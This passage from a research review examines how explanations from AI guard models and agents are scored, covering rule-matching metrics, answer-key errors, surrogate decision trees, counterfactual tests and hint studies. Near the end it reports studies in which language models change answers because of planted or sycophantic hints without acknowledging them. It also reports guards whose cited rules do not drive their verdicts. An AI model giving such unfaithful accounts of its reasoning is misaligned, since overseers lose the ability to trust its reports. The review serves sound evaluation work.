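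The easiest level, L0, has only decisive and distractor rules. L1 adds exceptions and conditions, so the system can no longer judge each rule separately. L2 states the same kinds of rules using invented concepts that the policy defines, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

| Level | Rules per policy | Broken rules per case | GPT-5.5, exact match | Claude Opus 4.7, exact match |
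|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16.1 | 5.5 | 54.0% | 58.1% |
| L1 | 28.7 | 6.3 | 35.3% | 30.4% |
| L2 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 12.9% | 13.7% |

Since exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct list, Zhang and colleagues define two further metrics. For case i, let FPᵢ be the number of rules the system cites wrongly and FNᵢ the number it misses. The rule matching rate (RMR) at a threshold τ is the share of cases in which neither number exceeds a set fraction of the key:

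```
RMR@τ = share of cases with max(FPᵢ, FNᵢ) ≤ ⌊(1 − τ) · |Gᵢ|⌋
RMR   = average of RMR@τ for τ = 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0
```

The brackets mean rounding down. If a case breaks six rules, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 allow one missed rule and one wrongly cited rule, while 0.9 and 1.0 require a perfect list. A list with a single error therefore counts as half right. GPT-5.5's RMR was 70.7%, 56.8% and 32.9% at the three levels.

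The rule disagreement rate (RDR) pools all the cases and divides the number of errors by the number of rules that appear in either list:

```
RDR = Σ(FPᵢ + FNᵢ) / Σ|Pᵢ ∪ Gᵢ|
```

If the answer key lists rules R1 and R2 and the system cites R1 and R3, it has omitted R2 and wrongly cited R3. That makes two errors among three rules, or 67% disagreement. GPT-5.5's RDR was 10.3%, 15.3% and 30.8%.

These error rates roughly account for the low exact-match scores. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 10.3% chance of an error on each of 5.5 rules, it would get a perfect list in about 55% of L0 cases, and it did so in 54.0%. The same calculation gives 35% for L1, where the actual figure was 35.3%. For L2 it gives 8%, but the actual figure was 12.9%, so errors there probably cluster in the harder cases. GPT-5.5 gets about nine rules in ten right in the simplest cases, so reporting that it fails to identify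 the broken rules in almost half of them may make it sound much less accurate than it is.

The scores also exclude cases that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5. Counting those as failures would lower its average exact match from 34.9% to about 32%. Newer models may well do better.

At L0, models often matched a keyword without checking who had said it. GPT-5.5, for example, could treat a claim the chatbot had quoted or denied as one the chatbot endorsed. At L1, models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit it, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. Asking GPT-5.5 about one rule at a time, with any related rules already attached, raised its exact match at L1 from 35.3% to 51.5%, but lowered it from 54.0% to 47.8% at L0, where there are no related rules to find.

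### Newer guards and what their scores count

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) report all the main scores side by side in *AdaGuard* for guards that check recorded agent actions. Their test set has 1,000 cases, half of them compliant, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. AdaGuard-8B is a small model they trained for this task, and GPT-5.2 is a general model.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | AdaGuard-8B |
|---|---|---|
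| Decision accuracy | 76.1% | 89.5% |
| Violating cases flagged | 93.8% | 82.2% |
| Rule recall | 78.2% | 65.6% |
| Rule precision | 44.2% | 85.0% |
| Exact match, all cases | 52.7% | 77.1% |
| Exact match, violating cases only | 47.0% | 57.4% |

GPT-5.2 has the higher recall of the two systems, but more than half of the rules it cites are wrong. The other system scores higher on precision and exact match, so the ranking depends on which metric a paper reports.

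The last row follows from the published scores. AdaGuard-8B gave 771 exact answers, but 484 of them were correct reports that a compliant case broke no rule. That leaves 287 complete and correct lists for the 500 cases with a violation. The effect was most extreme for a guard called Laya, which gave exact answers in 318 cases (31.8%), only 17 of which involved a violation. Laya's software had cut off part of the input in every case, so these scores don't fairly measure what it can do, but they show how misleading the overall percentage can be.

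AdaGuard-8B's lead may come partly from its training on 10,939 examples from the same dataset, which would have taught it how the answer key's makers read their rules. Feng and colleagues also note that they did not verify the written analysis that comes before the list of rules.

In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure a coarser kind of match. Their guard retrieves policies from a library of 30 policies with 358 clauses, then reads them in full and judges the agent's behavior. The answer key names one policy per case, and the guard succeeds if that policy is among those it retrieves. The success rate rose from about 94.4% to 98.5% during training.

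Over the same period, the average number of policies that the guard retrieved rose from 1.9 to 3.2, and its reward did not penalize extras. If only the answer key's policy counts as correct, precision fell from about 50% to 31%. That standard is probably too harsh, because several policies can apply to one case, and the guard chose planted decoys less than 1% of the time. Still, some of the improvement could come from retrieving more policies. Even a perfect score would show only that the guard had opened the right document, not that it had relied on the right clause. Jiang and colleagues did not check whether the written rationale follows from the policy.

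Retrieval scores and verdict scores did not always rise together. When the library grew from 10 to 50 policies, the
share of cases in which the guard retrieved the policy in the answer key fell from 99.4% to 97.1%, but its F1 score for detecting unsafe behavior rose from 86.1 to 87.9.

### A 95% score for decisions

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe the Pre-Action Governance Reasoning Loop (PAGRL) in *Think Before You Act*. Before each important action, an agent retrieves the rules that apply, writes out whether the action complies, and then proceeds, corrects itself or asks a human. The researchers tested PAGRL on ordering supplies for supermarkets and report 95% accuracy and "complete reasoning trace auditability". The accuracy figure does not mean that 95% of the agent's reasons were correct.

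The 95% is decision accuracy. The agents made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs, ten for each of four scenarios. Bandara and colleagues checked the written reasoning only for completeness and correct structure, and all 40 runs passed. In the two failures, the agent retrieved the right rules and recognized the conflict, but then made the wrong decision. Both would have passed a test that compared the retrieved rules with an answer key.

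The paper's examples also suggest that checking the rules would have found errors. In one scenario, an agent that deals with suppliers retrieves three rules, one of which applies only to a different agent that places orders. The decision was still right, so the error didn't affect the 95%.

### Errors in the answer key

All of these scores depend on the key being correct. That is fairly safe to assume for EICU-AC, since its key comes from comparing two lists. SafePyramid's key required more judgment. Language models wrote the policies, and three other models voted on whether the conversation broke each rule. Human experts reviewed random samples and agreed with the models more than 90% of the time.

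That is good agreement, but exact match is very sensitive to errors in the key. Under a policy with 33 rules, each case needs 33 correct labels. If 1% of the labels were wrong and the errors were independent, only 72% of these cases would have a fully correct key, and a perfect guard could score no higher.

An answer key can misstate the policy even when the rules are written as code. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes an audit that found mismatches between the policy text and the labels for τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. For example, the labels counted a reservation as "named" only if the user gave its six-character code, although users usually describe the trip. Writing a second program from the same rules can catch some errors. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) reports doing this with 20 rules and 456 recorded runs, and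 the two programs agreed every time. But the paper points out that both programs used the same interpretation of the rules, so their agreement is evidence only that the code implements that interpretation correctly.

A key can also be right about the decision and wrong about the reason, especially if it names one rule when several apply. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a test set in which the key for each case came from a program that evaluated a single rule. Human readers often relied on a second clause that the program ignored. In 36 cases, they agreed with the key about the outcome but not about which clauses decided it. They accepted only 23 of 40 answers that were supposed to be correct, and rejected most of the others for being incomplete or citing the wrong clause. If a system cited both clauses in such a case, its precision score would fall even though its answer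 was better than the key.

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of policy-based benchmarks, also reports problems with rule attribution in one benchmark and identical inputs with conflicting answers marked correct in another.

### A matching rule may not have decided the case

If the answer key is correct, a match shows that the policy contains the cited rule and that the rule applies to the case. A match doesn't show that every fact in the explanation is correct. For example, if the refund agent cites R1 but says the customer bought the item 52 days ago when it was 41, the rule still matches. As in the angry-tone case, a match also doesn't show that the rule influenced the decision.

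GuardAgent produces its verdict and its list of rules by running the same code. This is better evidence that the listed rules caused the verdict than GuardAgent's explanation accuracy is. But an operator can't learn from the list why the agent GuardAgent was checking tried to do something forbidden.

ShieldAgent checks each rule to produce its list of cited rules, but it reaches its verdict by combining the rules using weights learned from labeled examples. A rule with a weight near zero could appear in the list and match the answer key while having almost no effect on the verdict.

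In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between identifying the governing rule and basing the verdict on it. The guard they tested, Latent Policy Guard, correctly identified the rule's position in the policy 91% to 95% of the time. They then replaced that rule with one that permitted the behavior and left the rest of the case unchanged. The guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, although a guard that relied on the rule should have done so almost every time.

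## Explaining a learned policy through a simpler copy

Many agents have no written rules for an explanation to cite. Developers often train game-playing programs, robots and driving systems by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, set out the standard formal version. In state s the agent takes action a with probability π(a | s), where π is its learned policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, J, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

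```
J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ) ]
```

The resulting policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can read reasons directly from its numbers. A common solution is to train a simpler, readable model, called a surrogate, to copy the agent's decisions, and then take the reasons from the surrogate.

### Reading a reason from a decision tree

The usual surrogate is a decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no questions. The method has four steps:

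1. Run the trained agent and record each state it visits and the action it takes there.
2. Train a tree to predict the action from the state.
3. For the decision in question, answer the tree's questions from the top down until they lead to an action.
4. Report the questions and answers along that path as the reason.

A tree for a driving agent might look like this:

```
Is the car ahead closer than 20 m?
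  no:  keep going
  yes: is the gap closing faster than 2 m/s?
         no:  keep going
         yes: brake
```

If the car ahead is 14 meters away and the gap is closing at 5 meters per second, the stated reason for braking is that the car is close and getting closer quickly. Explaining a learned model through a simpler copy is an old idea. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists TREPAN, a 1995 method, among the early ways of extracting decision trees from neural networks.

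A path can include tests that are unnecessary for explaining even the tree's own decision. Suppose a tree first tests whether it is raining, then brakes for a close car either way. On a wet day the path includes the rain, although the tree would have braked in dry weather too. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reports unnecessary tests like this in trees from many sources, including trees that were provably as small as possible. The paper's algorithms remove these tests in negligible time. Establishing that the tree matches the agent is much harder.

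### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is the expected agreement between the copy and the agent over the states that the agent visits:

```
fidelity = P( copy(s) = agent(s) ),  with s drawn from the agent's visited states
```

Researchers estimate how often a decision tree chooses the same action as the policy it copies by comparing the two on recorded states kept out of the tree's training. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) used 20,000 such states to test trees copied from neural networks that coordinate groups of five to seven simulated drones. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time.

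That figure depended on features that Farooq and Iqbal designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees built on the drones' raw readings reached only 78.2%. A tree's explanations can use only the features people supplied, whether or not the network computes anything like them. The trees also had about 1,800 branching points at a depth of 15 questions, and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. A person could follow one path through a tree that size but could hardly check all of it. Size matters less for automatic verification, which is what Farooq and Iqbal wanted the trees for.

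A copy can also have high fidelity and still be useless as an explanation. Suppose a driving agent brakes in 10% of the states it visits. A copy that never brakes has 90% fidelity, but it can't explain any braking decision, and those are probably the decisions people will ask about. In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to report fidelity separately for each action. This copy would then score 100% on driving on and 0% on braking. Recorded behavior can be even more lopsided. For one agent that Qian and colleagues trained to play Ms. Pac-Man, the recorded runs contained only one action, so a tree with no questions that always chose that action would have had perfect fidelity.

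Someone asking about a single decision needs to know how reliable the copy is for that decision. *ReasonX* (2026) uses the fidelity of the leaf, the point where the decision's path through the tree ends. This is the estimated probability that the original model gives the same output as the tree at that leaf. A tree with 97% fidelity overall could have a leaf with 60% fidelity.

Plain agreement also counts every mistake equally, although some matter far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove that this measure can favor the worse of two copies. In their example, one copy moves as the agent does almost everywhere but misses the turn that leads to the reward, so it earns nothing. The other copy takes a different route and earns nearly the full reward, but it disagrees with the agent much more often. Their algorithm,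 VIPER, weights each state by the reward the agent can expect if it acts as usual, minus the reward it can expect after taking the worst possible action there.

This is a sensible way to get a copy that performs well, but it is less clearly suited to explanation, because the copy that took the other route would misdescribe many of the agent's moves. If the agent turned left, a copy that turns right and does nearly as well can't show a user why.

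Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that if a copy agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users who can't tell which tenth have no reason to trust any of them. She recommends using readable models for important decisions instead. Her claim about trust seems too strong where leaf fidelity is available, since it at least shows which explanations are risky. But the interesting behavior may be in the cases where the copy and the original disagree. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear copies that closely matched a neural network's outputs but missed the structure that made the network better at predicting the real data. In some cases the copies also predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on it.

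### Testing explanations on agents with known intentions

Fidelity scores the copy's actions, so a separate test is needed for the reasons. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* provides one with its hand-programmed agents, whose intentions the researchers knew. The main setting is a simulated disaster site with 20 rooms, where a medic rescues victims and an engineer clears rubble. The agents follow one of three policies:

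- Search: explore every room before clearing rubble or rescuing anyone.
- Rescue: clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as they turn up.
- Fixed: walk a set route and ignore everything else.

The researchers trained a decision tree to copy each agent. A tree's mistakes can lead it into states the agent never visited, where it has no examples to follow, so they used DAgger (dataset aggregation), a 2011 algorithm. DAgger runs the tree, records what the agent would have done in each state the tree reached, adds those answers to the training data and trains a new tree, repeating the process several times. The method doesn't use the agent's internals, but it requires running the agent on new states, so a log of past decisions would not be enough.

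The trees chose the same action as the agent 83% to 88% of the time for Search, 87% to 96% for Rescue and 100% for Fixed. They did so 78% of the time in Pac-Man and 75% in a small navigation game. The system explains a decision only when the tree and the agent agree on it, so the accuracy figures below exclude decisions where they disagreed.

For each decision, the system gives a language model the tree's path, a description of the setting and three sample explanations. The path can be long. One path in the prompt contains 32 tests, more than half of which only rule out locations for the engineer or the medic. The sample explanation for that path, written by a human expert, mentions only one test result, that there is rubble in room (2, 2). The language model must also select which tests to mention, and it can choose badly even if the tree copies the policy perfectly.

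A human expert then graded GPT-4's explanations on three points. The strategy is correct if the explanation identifies the agent's overall behavior, such as exploring first. The category is correct if the explanation identifies whether the agent is heading for a victim, rubble or an unexplored room. The goal is correct only if the explanation identifies the particular room. The table gives the share of correct explanations for Search agents. "Action samples" means that GPT-4 saw examples of states and actions instead of the tree path, and "neither" means that it saw only the current state and action.

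| Situation | GPT-4 was given | Strategy | Category | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term: target more than one step away | Tree path | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| | Action samples | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | Neither | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Short-term: target reached on this step | Tree path | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| | Action samples | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| | Neither | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ambiguous: Rescue would act the same way | Tree path | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
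| | Action samples | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Neither | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

In the long-term situations, 18 of the same 20 explanations correctly described the agent as exploring (a strategy score of 0.90), but only five identified where it was going (a goal score of 0.25). Both scores are quite uncertain because they come from one grader and a small sample.

The gap is probably partly due to the strategy question being easier. The three sample explanations in the prompt covered Search, Rescue and Fixed, so naming the strategy was close to choosing among three options, while the goal could be any of 20 rooms. The strategy question was still not trivial, since GPT-4 also had samples of all three behaviors under the other two methods and scored only 0.40 and 0.20.

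Leaving out the decisions that the tree got wrong also overstates the method's accuracy. The Search trees matched their agents about 85% of the time on average. If that rate also holds in long-term situations, the system produces an explanation with the right strategy for about 77% of decisions (0.85 × 0.90).

The researchers report that tree paths gave the most accurate explanations everywhere except in long-term situations under Rescue. But their table also shows the tree path scoring lower for short-term goals under Search, at 0.70 compared with 0.95 and 0.90 for the other methods. This may be because the other methods gave GPT-4 the full map, while a path includes only the facts that the tree tested.

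In ambiguous situations, GPT-4 never identified the Search strategy without the tree path, because it assumed that an agent at a disaster site would be trying to rescue people. When the agents did follow Rescue, the same assumption let GPT-4 score 0.70 on strategy with no information about their past behavior. An explainer can therefore score well on a sensible agent by describing what a sensible agent would do. Testing it on agents that behave oddly exposes this. When the agents followed Fixed, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 80% of cases with the tree path, 5% with action samples, and 0% with neither.

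GPT-4 could also predict correctly for the wrong reason. Given action samples from a Fixed agent, it correctly predicted the next action 65% of the time because it detected the agent's repeated moves north and south, but it never correctly identified why the agent moved that way.

These tests work because each agent has a single strategy that fits in a sentence. A trained network may have no such strategy to check an explanation against. The scores therefore show that GPT-4 can infer a simple intention from a path through a decision tree, but not that it can explain a typical trained agent. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that an explanation describes the real decision process, but they argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful.

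### What participants made of the explanations

To test whether the explanations were useful, the researchers recruited 29 participants, mostly university students. Each watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Explanations based on tree paths raised the odds of a correct prediction by a factor of 4 to 18 compared with no explanation, explanations based on action samples, and a plain list of the tests in the path. The paper's main text and appendix differ on which factor belongs to which comparison, but all three differences were statistically significant.

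Participants' predictions were not significantly worse with these explanations than with a human expert's. The researchers describe the two as on par, but only 16 pairs of predictions differed, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage for the expert.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They predicted much better with explanations based on tree paths than with those based on action samples, but did not significantly prefer them. In interviews, some said they liked an explanation based on action samples even though it did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been right for a different agent. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against confusing plausibility with faithfulness in this way.

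The explanations also contained hallucinations, false statements presented as fact. GPT-4 produced far fewer of them when given tree paths than with the other methods. It sometimes produced more when given action samples than when given neither samples nor paths, apparently because it was more cautious when it had less information. A lower hallucination rate was not associated with better predictions by either GPT-4 or the participants.

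The researchers asked participants to mark false statements and found no significant link between the marks and the real errors. They conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, which may be true, but the study is too small to show it. The estimated odds ratio was 1.6, and given its standard error, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3, meaning people mostly marked the wrong explanations, to about 10, meaning they were good at spotting errors.

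### Questioning a simulator

A tree path describes a pattern in the agent's past actions. Another approach is to change the scene and check whether the agent still acts the same way. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that does this for simulated traffic. A language model receives a question about a vehicle and a record of the scene. It can send four commands to a simulator: `remove` takes a vehicle out, `add` puts one in, `whatif` forces a vehicle to make a certain maneuver, and `what` returns what a vehicle was doing at a given time. The simulator reruns the scene, and the model reads the result and drafts an explanation. The model can repeat this for up to ten rounds before writing its final answer.

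In one scenario, an orange car cuts in front of a blue car and slows down to turn right, and the blue car moves to the left lane. When asked why, GPT-4.1 on its own answered that the orange car had moved ahead and created space. With AXIS, GPT-4.1 could test the scenario without the orange car, and the blue car stayed in its lane. The model then correctly answered that the blue car had changed lanes to avoid being slowed down.

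Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten scenarios, with up to three questions each. The judge model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 against one the researchers wrote. It also used each explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the language model alone and the number after it is for the same model with AXIS.

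| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without any explanation, the judge model predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions.

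AXIS raised correctness for every model and goal prediction accuracy for four of the five, but the comparison was biased in its favor. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues scored the drafts from all rounds and reported the one that the judge model rated highest for preference and correctness combined. They did not do this for the language model alone. An operator could not select drafts this way, because scoring their correctness requires already having the correct explanation. The samples are also small. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's improvement from 59% to 73% would be a change from 13 correct predictions to 16.

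Explanations with high correctness scores do not always help the judge model predict the agent's actions. With AXIS, o4-mini had the highest correctness of any model, but the judge model predicted the next action correctly from its explanations only 55% of the time, barely better than with no explanation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that longer explanations with more causes made prediction harder for the judge model. Llama's explanations without AXIS reduced correct predictions of the next action from 53% to 27%.

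AXIS performed poorly when a driver behaved irrationally or a vehicle was hidden from view. The language models seemed to assume that everyone follows the rules of the road, so they never proposed a simulation in which someone didn't. GPT-4 made a similar mistake at the disaster site when it assumed that the agents were rescuing people. A simulator can correct such an assumption only if the model proposes a simulation that tests it.

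Changing the scene in a simulator, as AXIS does, gives better evidence of what caused an action than a pattern in past behavior does. But the simulator must contain a model of how each vehicle decides, and its results apply to a real agent only if that model is accurate. The vehicles in these tests chose their actions by searching through possible plans, so the tests do not show how well AXIS would work with a trained network. If the simulator's vehicles were copies of trained agents, AXIS would have all the problems of surrogates.

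### Whether the same actions mean the same reasons

Explaining an agent through a copy relies on an inference from "the copy acts like the agent" to "the copy's reasons are the agent's reasons". The inference is weak even if fidelity is perfect. Suppose the refund agent had learned its behavior from rewards and had no rules in its instructions, and that over one week every customer with a late return was angry and all the others were polite. Two quite different rules would fit everything it did:

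| Return | Refuse if over 30 days | Refuse if the customer is angry |
|---|---|---|
| Observed: 12 days, polite | refund | refund |
| Observed: 41 days, angry | refuse | refuse |
| Not observed: 41 days, polite | refuse | refund |
| Not observed: 10 days, angry | refund | refuse |

A decision tree could copy the agent perfectly by splitting on either the date or the customer's tone. The data can't distinguish the two rules, so which one the tree uses might depend on something as trivial as the order of the columns. Either tree would have 100% fidelity, but one of them would give the wrong reason for every refusal. Another million returns of the same two kinds would not help. Distinguishing the rules would require a late return from a polite customer or an early return from an angry one.

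The ambiguous situations at the disaster site were easier than this. Search and Rescue chose the same action in those situations but acted differently in other states, which the trees had also learned from. That is probably why the tree paths could reveal the strategy.

Written summaries make it harder to notice that several different rules fit an agent's behavior. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes a method in which a language model summarizes an agent's whole policy from records of its behavior. The summaries closely resembled experts' analyses, and users strongly preferred them to demonstrations of the agent. But Admoni warns that fluent explanations may not reflect what drives the decisions, and that this becomes harder to check as summaries become more abstract. For example, "The agent drives carefully near other cars" would be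 a fair summary of either an agent that responds to distance or one that responds to brake lights. The method combines several candidate summaries into a consensus, which should reduce random variation but would not remove an assumption that all the candidates share.

Rudin gives a real example of wrongly assuming that a copy uses the same features as the original. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a copy could use race to approximate the scores of a system that used only age and criminal history. Rudin concludes that ProPublica's model did not show which features COMPAS used.

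In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how closely agreement on answers is tied to agreement on reasons. They compared eleven language models, none of which they had trained to copy another, on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much each model's confidence in "yes" over "no" changed. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation (r²) was 0.72 for the original answers but only 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. But the gap shrank when they analysed questions whose correct answer was "yes" separately from those whose correct answer was "no", and it reversed for questions that both models got right. The overall figures therefore overstate the gap, because some of the agreement on answers was only agreement about which answer was correct.

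Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) provide cleaner evidence in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, because they could verify which of their policies behaved identically. They trained 100 neural networks on the same examples of a taxi task, in which the taxi must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. A model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, showed that 82 of the networks visited the same states and took the same actions. Any one of the 82 would therefore be a copy of any other with 100% fidelity.

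Yet the networks differed in how strongly they responded to each feature of the state. The differences in the published rankings are mostly small. For example, fuel ranked second for some networks and third for others. These rankings alone would be weak evidence of different reasons, but the networks also behaved differently when the task changed. Gross and colleagues took five of the identical policies, which an operator could not have told apart by their behavior on the five-job task, and tested them on seven jobs. One policy always finished, one finished 94% of the time, one finished 18% of the time, and two never finished.

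## Changing the case to see which reasons mattered

If late returns always come from angry customers, the shop can't tell from past decisions whether the date or the tone caused the refusals. To find out, it can copy an old case, make the message polite, keep the date the same and run the agent again. A copy with one or more details changed is called a counterfactual case. If the refusal becomes a refund, tone influenced the decision, and the shop can check whether the agent's explanation mentioned tone.

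### Influence and mention

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version of this method, the Counterfactual Test, which Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023. The tester inserts a word into a question and runs the language model again. If the answer changes, the word was influential, and the tester checks whether the new explanation mentions it.

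In one example, Llama 2 70B was given a text about four horses pulling a carriage and asked whether the horses were scrawny. It answered that they may or may not be. When the text said "joyous horses", it answered that they were not scrawny, because they were joyous. The added word changed the answer, and the explanation mentioned it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an opposite example, in which Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer about whether a man was outdoors when "greyish" was added before "building", but did not mention the word in its explanation.

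Each test has one of four outcomes:

| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the factor changes the decision | Influential and mentioned | Influential only |
| Changing the factor leaves the decision the same | Mentioned only | Neither |

Suppose an angry customer asks for a refund on a sealed $80 item after 41 days, and the refund agent refuses, citing R1. The shop can change the date, the tone or the text of R1. The table shows what would happen under three explanations of the agent's behavior.

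| Change | Agent applies R1 as written | Agent has a 30-day habit and ignores R1 | Agent reacts to tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 days becomes 20 days | refund | refund | refuse |
| Angry message becomes polite | refuse | refuse | refund |
| R1's limit becomes 60 days | refund | refuse | refuse |

If the agent reacts to tone and not to the date, the date is "mentioned only" and tone is "influential only", even though the stated reason would match an answer key perfectly. The test also has to change R1 because many shops have a 30-day limit, which a language model could have learned in training and could apply regardless of its instructions.

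### Turning the four outcomes into a score

The simplest score is the share of influential factors that the explanations mention. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model can get 100% by repeating the whole question as its explanation. In their experiments, Llama 2 70B mentioned 76% of influential words on a set of common-sense questions and 71% on the task with the horses. But its explanations for the common-sense questions tended to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned influential words hardly more often than other words.

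Their alternative is the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT). It measures the correlation between how far each change shifts the model's answer and whether the explanation mentions the change:

```
TVD = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|
CCT = corr(mention, TVD)
```

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the change, and "mention" is 1 or 0. TVD stands for total variation distance. A CCT of 1 means that mentions match influence perfectly, and 0 means that they give no information about it. Llama 2 70B scored 0.41 on the task with the horses and 0.08 on the common-sense questions, which reverses the earlier ranking.

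Measuring probabilities also shows influence that doesn't change the decision. If an angry message raises the refund agent's probability of refusing from 1% to 49%, the decision probably stays the same even though tone had a large effect. A rise from 49% to 51% makes refusal the more likely decision, but the effect of tone is tiny.

Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so the 2025 paper introduces Phi-CCT, which uses only whether the decision changed. Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT across the experiments, while the simple share of influential words mentioned accounted for 9%. If a, b, c and d are the numbers of cases that are influential and mentioned, influential only, mentioned only and neither, then:

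```
Phi-CCT = (a·d − b·c) / √((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d))
```

The table gives three invented sets of 1,000 tests. "Agreement" is the share of tests in which the factor was both influential and mentioned, or neither.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B, balanced cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential and mentioned | 2 | 45 | 450 |
| Influential only | 48 | 5 | 50 |
| Mentioned only | 48 | 95 | 50 |
| Neither | 902 | 855 | 450 |
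| Agreement | 90.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Phi-CCT | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Agent A has the highest agreement, but its explanations don't help identify which factors influenced its decisions. They mention 4% of the factors that did (2 of 50) and 5% of those that didn't (48 of 950). Agreement is high only because most changes had no effect and the explanations rarely mentioned the changed factor. An agent that never mentioned any factor would have higher agreement, at 95%.

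Agent B is equally informative in both of its columns, since it mentions 90% of influential factors and 10% of the others. Its Phi-CCT differs because influence is rare in one set and common in the other. Siegel and colleagues derive the relationship, where h is the share of influential factors mentioned, f is the share of other factors mentioned, and k is the ratio of influential to other cases:

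```
Phi-CCT = √k·(h − f) / √((h·k + f)·((1 − h)·k + (1 − f)))
```

Random changes rarely affect a model's answer. On one dataset, only 1.4% of inserted words changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B. When so few changes matter, mentions of words that had no effect lower the correlation more than omissions of words that did, so short explanations score better than long ones. A Phi-CCT score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the changes affected the answer.

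Their remedy, F-AUROC, does not depend on that share. The tester asks for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plots h against f for each. The area under the curve is 0.5 if mentions are uninformative and 1 if they are perfect. Larger models within each family scored higher, and so did models that were better at the tasks.

That is encouraging, but the tasks were common-sense questions, where the researchers note that a good model's real reason is usually also the one that sounds right. The refund agent's tone problem is different because the real reason would embarrass the shop.

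### Hints that change the answer

Other experiments insert a factor that a model ought to ignore or admit to. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) describe the best-known early version in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. In that experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) added a suggested answer to the prompt, or gave examples in which the right answer was always option A. A model failed if the hint changed its answer but its written reasoning didn't mention the hint. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that models trained to reason at length also often fail to acknowledge hints.

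The measured rate at which models acknowledge hints depends heavily on the grader. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models acknowledged influential hints 69.7% of the time when graded by a Claude Sonnet model, and 82.6% when graded by a combination of text matching and a second language model. For sycophancy hints, which invite a model to agree with the user, the two rates differed by 43 percentage points. The models also acknowledged hints in their reasoning but left them out of their final answers, so the rate also depends on which text the grader reads.

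Hint tests usually count only the cases where the hint changed the answer. They have the same weakness as the simple score, because a model that mentioned every hint would pass whether or not the hints affected its answers.

### Training models to mention what influenced them

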